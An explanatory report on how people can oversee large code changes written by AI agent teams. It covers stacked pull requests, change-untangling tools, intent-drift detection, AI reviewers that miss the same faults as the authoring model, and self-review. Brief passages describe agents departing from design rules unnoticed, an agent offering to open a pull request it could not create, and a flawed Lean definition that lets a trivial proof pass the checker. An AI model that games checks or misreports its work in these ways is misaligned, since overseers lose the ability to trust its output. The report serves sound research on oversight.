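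Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. An earlier trial with 20 participants found a larger difference in scores.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails) and narrowest on questions about reading code. The planned analysis did not include this breakdown, but the result makes sense because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, while both groups had code to read.

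Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who delegated everything averaged 39%. Two others also had the assistant write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the comparison shows only that people can use AI and still learn.

Shen and Tamkin studied people learning a library for about an hour, not experienced reviewers checking agents' work. Their result matters for review if it also holds over months on a codebase that agents write. Developers who supervise agents run into fewer errors first-hand than those who write the code, so they get less of the practice that probably helped the group without AI.

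## Can a very large change be explained or divided so that a person can follow it?

A reviewer who can't follow 5,000 changed lines at once might be able to follow them in smaller parts, or with a good explanation of their purpose. But *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined multiple tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejecting them.

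### Stacks of small pull requests

Developers can divide a large change into a stack, a series of small pull requests that each build on the previous one. A reviewer who opens one sees only how it differs from the pull request below it. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced built-in support for stacks in July, including a map of where each pull request fits in the larger change.

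Under the rules in GitHub's guide to the feature, *Stacked pull requests*, the third pull request in a stack of three can merge only once all three have the required approvals and have passed the automated checks. If the author revises the first, the other two need rebuilding on top of it. All the branches must be in the same repository, so an outside contributor who works in a separate copy can't submit a stack.

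Most claims that stacks improve reviewing come from GitHub and its customers. The announcement quotes TED's chief technology officer, who says that AI had made pull requests so large that reviewers struggled, and that stacks made reviews faster and more accurate. It gives no measurements of accuracy. InfoQ (2026) repeats a launch announcement's claim that, among 1.5 million pull requests, those of 200 to 400 lines had 40% fewer defects than larger ones and got approval three times faster.

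That comparison doesn't show that splitting a change makes it safer, because small changes are often easier to begin with. It could even be consistent with splitting making a change less safe. If the defect count is per pull request, and a 900-line change averages one defect while a 300-line change averages 0.6, three 300-line changes would average 1.8 defects in total.

Stacks also leave the total amount of reading the same. Bun's million-line change would have made about 2,500 pull requests of 400 lines each.

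### Separating mixed edits

If an agent has already mixed several purposes in one change, a program can try to group the edits by purpose, which researchers call untangling. An early tool, EpiceaUntangler, recorded developers' edits as they made them and used clues such as the time between two edits. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) reported a median success rate of 91% and an average of 75%. A later tool, Flexeme, doesn't need the recordings and reached 81%, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026).

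Many of these tools look for structural links, such as one function calling another. *Atomizer* (2026) argues that structure alone doesn't show what the edits are for, and describes a tool of the same name that uses language models to infer that purpose.

Even a sensible grouping of edits can leave the program broken when only some of the groups have been applied. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up its default storage method in a list. One edit replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list, and another changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. If either edit is applied without the other, the default is missing from the list and the program fails to load, so the two have to be applied together.

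Their tool, RucTangle, avoids such breaks by running the code after each step:

1. It cuts the change into small edits. An agent reads them alongside the codebase, groups them by purpose, puts the groups in order and writes a message for each. Each group becomes a commit.
2. It checks that every edit is in exactly one group. Then it applies the commits in order, and after each one checks that the project's tests can load.
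3. If a check fails, it tries a different order. If that doesn't help, the agent gets the error message and revises the groups, up to twice.
4. If the code still doesn't run, it merges the failing commit with the next one, and keeps merging until the code runs.

The final code is identical to the original change. Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle on 131 changes written by an agent, with a median of 350 added lines, and compared it with four other methods. One of these made a commit for each file, and another made a commit for each block of neighbouring edits. Armchr and Atomizer both use language models.

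| Method | Average number of commits | Histories that ran after every commit | Tests that broke temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per block | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

The 100% figure is partly built in, because the last step merges commits until the code runs. But RucTangle fell back on a single commit for only 0.8% of the changes. The low rate of broken tests is stronger evidence, because the tool only checks whether tests load and never uses their results to choose the groups.

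Jiang and colleagues didn't score how accurately RucTangle sorts edits by purpose, because a change can have more than one reasonable split. Instead, they tested whether its output helps agents repair faulty changes. Giving agents the divided history and a pointer to the suspect commit raised one model's success rate from 27% to 31% and another's from 31% to 36%. Of the other four models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The test didn't include human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they would find more faults in the divided history.

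### How much of a 5,000-line change needs close reading?

Dividing a change saves the most time when it separates edits that a machine can check from edits that need judgment. In an invented example, an agent team submits a 5,000-line change to the online shop's code, and the author divides it into a stack of three smaller changes.

The first pull request renames `Order` to `Purchase` throughout the codebase. A reviewer can repeat the rename with an automatic tool, compare the result with the agents' version, and read only the 40 lines that differ.

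The second changes an interface, the agreed way for one part of a program to use another. The payment function used to return only true or false. It now returns "paid", "failed" or "unknown", where "unknown" means the payment service didn't reply. The new definition takes 60 lines, and eight lines change in each of 80 places that use the result. Seventy of these places follow one pattern. The reviewer reads the definition, the ten exceptions and a sample of ten from the seventy.

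The third adds the new behaviour, which is to retry a payment when the result is "unknown". The reviewer reads all of it.

| Pull request | Changed lines | Lines to read closely |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | 3,800 | 40 |
| Interface change | 700 | 220 |
| New behaviour | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 760 |

At 400 lines an hour, close reading takes 1.9 hours instead of 12.5. Most of the saving comes from not reading the whole rename closely, which is safe only if the reviewer makes the comparison. An agent could have altered a condition in those 3,800 lines, and a reviewer who trusted the title "Rename Order to Purchase" would probably miss it. The sample also leaves 480 lines of the interface change unread. A reviewer would save far less time on a change that consists mostly of new behaviour.

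### Faults between the parts

A reviewer can be right to approve each part of a change and still miss a fault in how the parts work together. Suppose the shop's stock code is one of the 80 places that use the payment result, and it puts an item back on sale unless the result is "paid". That is reasonable in the second pull request, because the shop tries each payment only once then.

The third pull request, which adds retries, makes the stock code wrong. When a customer's first payment attempt returns "unknown", the stock code puts the item back on sale and someone else buys it. The retry then succeeds, so two customers have paid for one item. The person reviewing the retries sees 500 sound lines, none of which are in the stock code.

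The automated checks on the third pull request run on the code from all three layers, so a test with two customers and a late reply would catch this, but someone would have to think of writing it. A reviewer could also look up everything that uses the payment result, including code outside the diff. In a team organised like Cursor's, separate workers might write the two parts without communicating, so the agents could miss the problem too.

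### What experiments say about size and order

The most direct test of dividing a change found little effect on fault detection. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game. The change reorganised existing code, added new behaviour for an enemy, and contained three planted faults. Half of the participants received it as one pull request and half as two.

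| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The groups understood the purpose of the change about equally well. Di Biase and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which students answered questions about a change more accurately, and in about the same time, when it was divided. A 100-line change is small enough to follow whole, so neither experiment rules out a larger benefit from dividing a 5,000-line change.

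A size limit is hard to derive from project histories. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests and checked whether developers later changed the same files to fix bugs. Later fixes were least common for pull requests with about ten files, and more common for very small and very large ones. But even among files listed first, 57% were involved in a later fix. That share is too high for the measure to identify faults that a particular review missed, and the measure may partly reflect how often developers change a file.

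In the same research, each additional file lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%, so adding ten files would lower them by about 60%.

Reviewers also pay less attention to files that come later. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people looked for two faults planted in different files. For one of the faults, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. A reviewer with a 60% chance of finding it in the first file would have about a 35% chance in the last. Position made no difference for the other fault. GitHub lists files alphabetically, but only 10% of 1,355 developers in an earlier survey by Rahman, Codabux and Roy thought this was the best order.

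Many reviewers already choose the order in which they review files. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that the comments on 45% of 23,241 pull requests didn't follow the default alphabetical order of the files. Some reviewers started with the largest edits, and others with the tests or with the files most similar to the pull request's description. Reviewers who didn't follow the default order commented on a larger share of the files and approved slightly less often. This could be because a better order helps, or because careful reviewers are more likely to choose one.

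A tool can also arrange a change by how the code runs. Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) describe one they built in *CG-Diff*. It starts with a changed function that no other changed function calls, and shows it together with the changed functions it calls, then the ones those call. At the online shop, a reviewer would see the checkout function, then the payment function, then the one that creates the reference number, even if they were in three files.

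This order suits some changes better than others. In a typical pull request, only 30% of the changed functions had such a link to another changed function. Seven developers who tried the tool found it easier to get an overview of the change and move around in it, though some lost track when one function appeared in several places. Gyawali and colleagues told them to understand the change, not to find as many faults as possible, so the study doesn't measure how well they find faults with the tool.

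### Reasons recorded at the time and reasons inferred later

However well an author divides a change, the diff doesn't contain the reasons for it. Reviewers seem to want those reasons more when AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found no evidence that this preference depended on reviewing experience.

A reason inferred from the code can differ from the one written down when the decision was made. At the online shop, retries stop after 50 seconds because the payment service has a 60-second limit on reference numbers, as the worker's handoff note explains. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI that has only the diff why retries stop then. It might answer that customers shouldn't wait too long. That sounds sensible, but a reviewer who believed it might raise the retry limit.

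Generated summaries and guided walkthroughs have the same weakness if they rely on the code alone. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's descriptions did. Matching the code is a weak test of an explanation, because a description that only restated every edit would match well without explaining why the edits were made.

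Some teams therefore keep plans with the code, as OpenAI's engineers did with their decision logs. According to a post on Hyrax's company blog, *When the PR Is the Wrong Artifact to Review* (2026), Anthropic published a process in August 2026 in which a statement of intent, a specification and a plan come before the diff. Files like these record what people wanted at the start, but they can become outdated if an agent departs from the plan and nobody updates them.

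Meta built a system, called ARCTIC, that looks for such departures. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, explain how it works:

1. It reads the developer's conversation with the agent, along with any plan and linked documents, and lists what the developer wanted. It doesn't look at the code in this step.
2. Separately, it describes what the code does without reading the conversation.
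3. It compares the two and gives a drift score from 0 to 100. The score rises if the agent left out something the developer wanted or added something risky that nobody had requested.
4. It selects a few parts of the diff that most need a person's attention.

The reviewer sees the results on one screen, with a summary of the agent's main steps as a guided walkthrough. In Maddila and colleagues' example, a summary of the code would mention a new five-second timeout. The intent behind it would be to stop the application from hanging when an outside service doesn't respond.

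The system was good at listing the intentions behind a change. On 121 changes, about 88% of the intentions it listed matched ones a researcher had written down, and it found about 88% of those on the researcher's list. It correctly classified most changes that had followed the developer's wishes or departed badly from them, but only about 35% of those in between. It was much worse at selecting the parts a person should read. In 208 changes with known problems, the parts it selected covered about 10% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. That was three times the share found by Meta's existing AI reviewer, but a person who read only the selected parts would miss most of the problems reviewers had raised.

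Meta then let some authors merge changes without a colleague's prior review if ARCTIC's results were good. Meta attributes no defects to these changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Not every revert is due to a fault, and both rates are low, but the difference doesn't support the claim that skipping prior review did no harm. Meta also evaluated its own system, and authors chose whether to use the new interface.

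With an agent team, the developer's conversation may contain little more than the opening instructions, so a system like this would also need the planner's messages to recover a reason such as the 60-second limit.

### Do explanations make reviewers more accurate?

Researchers have often measured how an explanation makes people feel about a tool or their own judgment, but trusting an AI more helps only if it is right. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that people trusted an AI reviewer more when it highlighted lines and explained its reasoning beside them. Explanations in ordinary review comments didn't raise trust significantly.

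In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and Kaul (2026) tested diagrams that show how an agent's change alters a program's structure. The diagrams helped developers notice unexpected restructuring and edits outside the requested scope. Sahni and colleagues conclude that such tools should make developers confident in their own evaluation rather than in the agent. That is a better aim, but a confident reviewer can still be wrong. In the experiment with assertions, poor explanations made programmers less accurate and more confident.

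A wrong explanation can mislead agents too. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that kept reconsidering a correct repair because the repair conflicted with a misleading commit message.

Explanations are more useful when they contain something the reviewer can check. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared AI reviewers that gave only a verdict with ones that also explained it and proposed a fix. Those that gave only a verdict accepted 1.0% of faulty programs and the others accepted 0.8%, so explaining barely changed the AI's accuracy. But it gave developers a specific fault to look for and a fix they could run against the tests. For a reviewer at the online shop, an explanation that mentions the 60-second limit is more useful than "improves reliability" because they can check the limit in the payment service's documentation.

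### Making the reasons part of the contribution

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose that outside contributors submit checkable reasons before the project considers any code. They argue that code is an incomplete record of intent because it preserves the outcome but not the failed attempts or the assumptions that remained uncertain. Attaching the agent's whole conversation wouldn't solve this, because it can contain outdated conclusions and private information, and reviewers would have to read it instead of the code.

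The process has seven stages:

1. A contributor develops and tests a change with an agent.
2. A second agent condenses the conversation, code and test results into a package.
3. A third agent puts the package into a form the project's reviewers like, such as a design memo or a list of risks.
4. The contributor corrects the package and takes responsibility for its claims.
5. The reviewers decide from the package whether they want the change.
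6. If they do, the project's own agent writes the code afresh.
7. The reviewers examine that code in the usual way.

For the checkout fix, some of the package might look like this:

| Part of the package | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | Try a payment up to three times within 50 seconds |
| Constraint | Stop before the service forgets the reference number, after 60 seconds |
| Evidence | A test in which a repeat after 60 seconds charges the customer twice |
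| Rejected alternative | An overnight queue, because customers would leave unsure whether they had paid |
| Open question | Does the service guarantee the full 60 seconds? |

A reviewer could reject the idea at stage five without reading any code. If the idea goes ahead, the reviewer can check the new code against the stated constraint, though a large change is still large at stage seven. Zhang and Sun accept that the process adds work, and too much for small fixes. Rewriting the code makes sense when a project doesn't trust an outsider's version, but a company using its own agent team could keep the package and skip the rewriting stage.

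In their trial, they checked only that they could produce such packages. They used seven merged pull requests of at most 350 lines, worked from the public descriptions and code instead of agents' conversations, and scored the results themselves. All seven packages linked their claims to evidence. None of the ordinary summaries did, but they were unlikely to, since they contained only the title, a shortened description and a list of files. Both formats conveyed the purpose of all seven changes.

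The packages did poorly on constraints, giving general ones, such as which files the change should touch, but few that were specific to the project. The 60-second limit is a project-specific constraint, and it would have been in the agents' messages, which the trial left out. Zhang and Sun warn that an orderly package can look more credible than it is, especially if the agent that writes it states a guess as fact. They want each claim marked as confirmed by a person, inferred from the record or unsupported.

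### Drift across many changes

Even well-explained changes can gradually make a codebase worse. In *Beyond the 'Diff'*, Casserini and colleagues (2026) describe "agentic entropy", in which agents make changes that each work but together move a program away from its intended design. As this continues, they argue, reviewers understand less of the system and become less able to notice when the next change departs from that design.

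In one example, a web application's design requires all database requests to go through one module. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster. The agent stores frequently used results in memory, but fills that store by querying the database directly. The code passes its tests and the catalogue gets faster. The diff shows an added import and a database query, which look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the rule.

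Casserini and colleagues propose giving agents machine-readable design rules, recording their plans and actions, and turning the record into a graph. The graph would mark, for example, a step where an agent planned to query the database directly for speed. Reviewers would still read the diff, but they should also be able to reconstruct the main steps themselves. If they couldn't, the team would treat that as a warning that people were losing their understanding of the system.

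The proposal includes an example but no test on reviewers. A program that checks which parts of the code may use the database would catch the violation in the example without the agent's reasoning. Thoughtworks' *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026) describes teams at the consultancy combining such rule checkers with language models, which look for violations that fixed rules can't express. The recorded reasoning would show why the agent broke the rule, which could help a reviewer decide whether to correct the code or change the rule.

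For an agent team, the graph could become as hard to follow as the code. Someone would have to decide which steps to leave out, and the reviewer would have to rely on that choice.

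## Can AI systems take over the reviewing?

When a change is too large for people to read even after someone has divided and explained it, another AI system can review it instead and comment on it, approve it or reject it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers already look at most pull requests. Whether they could replace people depends on how many faults they find and whether they miss the same faults as the agents that wrote the code.

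### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that is given a diff and asked to look for problems. It's quick, but it can't see the rest of the codebase. In the online shop's change, it would miss the stock code that lets two customers buy one item, because that code isn't in the diff that adds the retries.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports how context affects AI code review. People judged AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for reviewing improved the results further.

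Some AI reviewers also try out the changed program. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an agent that starts the servers, opens a browser and sends requests as a user would. It posts a verdict along with its commands, their output and screenshots. If it still can't verify something after trying several approaches, it reports that.

Other systems divide the review among several agents. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a product of that name, describes these steps:

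1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem.
2. A verification step checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves, and discards false alarms.
3. The system removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.
4. It comments on the lines concerned and adds a summary.

By default the system looks for bugs that would break software in use, and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change this with a file of instructions, for example to skip generated files or to report no more than five minor issues. The system never approves or blocks a pull request.

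A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Cate's agents open about two pull requests an hour, so reviewing them all would cost roughly $700 to $1,200 a day.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right. Recall is the share of a change's faults that the reviewer finds. Filtering out doubtful comments usually raises precision and lowers recall.

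Suppose a change contains ten faults and an AI reviewer makes 20 comments, eight of which identify a real fault. A filter then removes the 12 comments with the lowest confidence. Ten of those are false alarms, but two identify real faults.

| | Comments | Faults identified | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| After filtering | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |

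Developers now have far fewer comments to check, but they will never hear about two of the faults the system had found.

OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues consider a comment worth showing when its expected benefit is positive:

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

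For example, suppose a correct comment saves an hour of work, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save only five minutes, it isn't worth showing, however likely it is to be right.

The best threshold may be different for an agent team. When agents check the comments themselves, false alarms take up little of anyone's time. Missing a fault is also more serious if no person will read the code. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction. When it uses automated checks to train models that write code, it accepts more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

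A company can estimate an AI reviewer's precision by asking developers which comments were right, but it can't measure recall on a real project, just as it can't measure how many faults people catch. Most published figures on AI reviewers are therefore about their comments and give little information about the faults they missed.

### What developers do with AI suggestions

Developers reject most of the code that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Many of the comments included replacement code that the developer could accept directly. Developers adopted 16.6% of these suggestions when they came from an AI reviewer and 56.5% when they came from a person.

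AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. Developers adopted about 14,600 of the AI suggestions and 14,500 of those from people. Among suggestions about defects, they adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and 330 from people. This gap may overstate how many more bugs the AI reviewers found, because people may often describe a bug without writing the fix. Still, AI reviewers contributed a lot despite their low adoption rate. Developers had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from people.

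An adoption rate also doesn't measure precision. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably identified a real problem. These cases may not be typical, because more than 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply.

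When people reviewed code, their conversations had 11.8% more rounds if an agent had written it than if a person had (about 2.0 comments instead of 1.76). Some of the increase may be because agents tend to answer comments. In one conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and, when the reviewer asked where it was, replied that it couldn't create one.

### Faster decisions, but not clearly better reviews

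The same researchers studied whole projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (July 2026). They used 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects to compare three periods in each project's history. Each project had no generative AI reviewers in the first period, used language models that commented on changes in the second, and began using agents that could look up context and run tools in the third.

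Decisions became faster in two of the three groups of projects:

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | Change once agents reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Quickly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |
| Quickly, with the earlier language models | 22% | 5.4 | No significant change |

Dividing the time by the number of lines can exaggerate the gain. If a typical pull request grows from 500 to 800 lines and still takes four days, the time per 1,000 lines falls from eight days to five. In the two faster groups, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But pull requests that took longer than two days became less common, so some of the improvement is probably real.

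Zhong and colleagues judged quality by counting warning signs in the review process, such as an empty description or a change of more than 500 lines. These signs didn't become significantly rarer in any group, and they became more common in projects that had quickly adopted the earlier language models. Most of that increase came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one AI reviewer look at everything will show this sign almost automatically, so the results don't show whether reviewers caught more faults or fewer.

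In most reviews that an agent started, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment, which suggests how the time was saved. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

### Does a second model notice what the first one missed?

An AI reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the author and other reviewers. If two reviewers each miss half of the faults and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the faults will get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share can be as high as half.

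*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers accept code that is plausible but wrong. It used 90 patches (small changes) that various agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and further checks. Three Anthropic models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smallest, Haiku 5.5) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting for how much work a model does before answering. They could read the codebase and run their own tests.

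Raising Opus's effort from low to high cut the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67% to 45%. It rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. But its verdicts at high effort were almost the same as at medium.

Raising effort from medium to high helped the two smaller models more than the largest one. Sonnet went from accepting 60% of the wrong patches to 49%, and Haiku from 64% to 51%. All nine combinations of model and effort still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, so Shen and colleagues conclude that AI review of this kind should complement tests, not replace them.

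They also counted that about 16.7% of agents' Django patches that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, 1,000 patches would include 167 wrong ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 at high effort | about 76 | about 48 |
| Haiku 5.5 at high effort | about 85 | about 95 |

The figures in the last column are rough because the experiment included only 35 correct patches. A review by Haiku cost less than a cent, about a fifteenth as much as a review by Opus. A team might therefore choose Opus for payment code and Haiku for an internal tool.

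In the paper's data, the two models also often missed the same patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 13 wrong patches would have got past both, but 21 did. Rejecting a patch whenever either model objected would have stopped 34 wrong patches, five more than using Opus alone. Asking the same model twice would probably add even less, because Opus gave the same verdict in all 20 reviews that the researchers repeated.

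This overlap doesn't prove that the models share a weakness, since some patches may simply be harder to judge. Some of the labels may also be wrong. The stricter tests come from the project's official fixes, and a language model wrote some of them. AI agents helped the researchers recheck the labels, and 11 of the 90 changed after the reviews were finished. Opus also compared each failing test with the original bug report. It judged that the report clearly asked for the behaviour being tested for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and that it didn't for 32. If that is right, many of the supposed mistakes were reasonable decisions to accept a patch. But Opus was also one of the models under test, and no person checked those judgments. An Opus agent also analysed the data and drafted the paper, and Shen develops a product that uses AI reviewers in this way.

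In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect in its own feedback.

### When an agent reviews its own work

Shen and colleagues didn't test whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code. OpenAI's figures come closer to testing this, because the same underlying model, Codex, writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in people's. When they gave it less computing power, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's.

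Shared weaknesses would produce this pattern, but so would harder bugs, because an agent usually fixes the easy ones before anyone reviews its work. The test may also have overstated the reviewer's ability, because it only used bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It could not count bugs that both AI reviewers miss. In everyday use, 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's pull requests led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. OpenAI concluded that reviewing hadn't become meaningfully weaker.

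Models could share errors because they learned from the same public code. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official Django fixes from the bug reports alone, and it reproduced 67% of the lines it could not have copied from the reports. When reviewing patches at high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong ones if it remembered the whole fix and 31% if it remembered only part. It may have been comparing patches with the remembered fix instead of checking what they did, though the remembered cases could also have been harder.

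A second source of shared errors is missing information. At the online shop, the reason for the 50-second limit is in the planner's messages and one worker's handoff note. An AI reviewer that sees only the code has no more information about that reason than the agent that wrote the limit, even if the reviewer uses another company's model. Changing models may help with faulty reasoning, but it can't supply the missing information. When a team of agents divides its work this way, giving the reviewer the planner's messages might help more than changing models.

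Self-review is already common. Kerner (2026) reported in VentureBeat, a technology news site, on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by the publication LeadDev. Of these respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if companies want a separate reviewer, sponsored the survey. However, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

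GitHub conversations show the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues found 928 in which an agent was the first to comment on an agent's code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. These conversations are a tiny part of their data, and they could recognise an agent only by its account name.

### The best case for AI review

An AI reviewer can be useful even if it misses 40% of faults, because many changes would otherwise get a quick glance or no review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it used its own system, and 54% did afterwards. The system found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, an average of 7.5 each. In one case it flagged a single changed line that would have stopped people from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that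 they would have missed it.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share is probably higher, because someone who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it. OpenAI used a stronger measure, how often authors changed their code after a comment from its reviewer. They did so 52.7% of the time, a much higher rate than Zhong and colleagues found for AI suggestions on GitHub, though the two measures and the groups of developers differ. Trębacz and colleagues also reported that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but gave no numbers.

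Meta has gone further and lets a system merge some changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), an article from outside the company, reports that the system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes caused problems in live software at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. The system takes risk into account, so the changes it merges are probably safer to begin with. The comparison is good evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but it doesn't show that AI reviews them better than people would.

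Some developers already leave all the reading to AI. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) says he no longer reads code, except for critical infrastructure and software that could endanger lives. He sets the task and its limits, has a second family of models review the work, and requires evidence for every finding. His routine addresses some of the problems Shen and colleagues report, since a model that has to demonstrate a fault is less likely to raise a false alarm, but it helps less with faults that no model reports.

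Even so, reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey who used AI had no less trouble keeping up.

### Intent, understanding and responsibility

An AI reviewer that found every bug would still not do everything a human reviewer does. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, more than 95% of AI comments were about improving the code or fixing defects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. People also shared knowledge of the project, and developers adopted 76% of the suggestions based on it, the highest rate for any type. AI reviewers made too few such suggestions to measure.

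An AI reviewer could learn to ask why a change was made, but it would need someone who could answer. The planner may never have told the reason to the worker agent that made the change.

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how their system fits together as a side effect of reviewing. People can learn from an AI reviewer's report that a change is sound, but they won't learn as much about the system as they would by reading the code. A team that leaves all the reviewing to AI may later have nobody who can judge a finding on which the models differ.

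Responsibility also stays with people. Anthropic calls approval "a human call". LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% chose the person who requested the change, and 14% the person who approved it. With an agent team, the person who requested a change might have to answer for code they have never seen.

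## Can people check something smaller than the code?

A person can write down the requirements the result must meet and have a program check them, instead of reading the change. The person then reads a page or two, however long the change is. This works best for formal proofs, which are mathematical arguments written so precisely that a computer can check every step.

### How a proof checker works

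Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted program, called the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a thousand agents wrote the proof, or how clumsy the proof is.

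A person still has to read the statement, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. Most Lean proofs use the same three standard axioms. A mistake in a definition can make a valid proof worthless, as in this invented example:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d ≤ p

theorem sum_of_two_primes (n : Nat) (h : n > 2) (even : 2 ∣ n) :
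    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n := …
```

The theorem looks like Goldbach's conjecture, a claim from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But the definition of a prime ends with `d ≤ p` where it should have `d = p`. No divisor of a number is larger than the number, so `d ≤ p` is always true, and every whole number above 1 counts as prime. An agent could then prove the theorem by writing each even number as 2 plus the rest, such as 12 = 2 + 10. Lean would accept the proof because it is a correct proof of a trivial statement.

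The opposite mistake is easier to discover. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that applies to all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so people would notice the mistake when every attempt at a proof failed.

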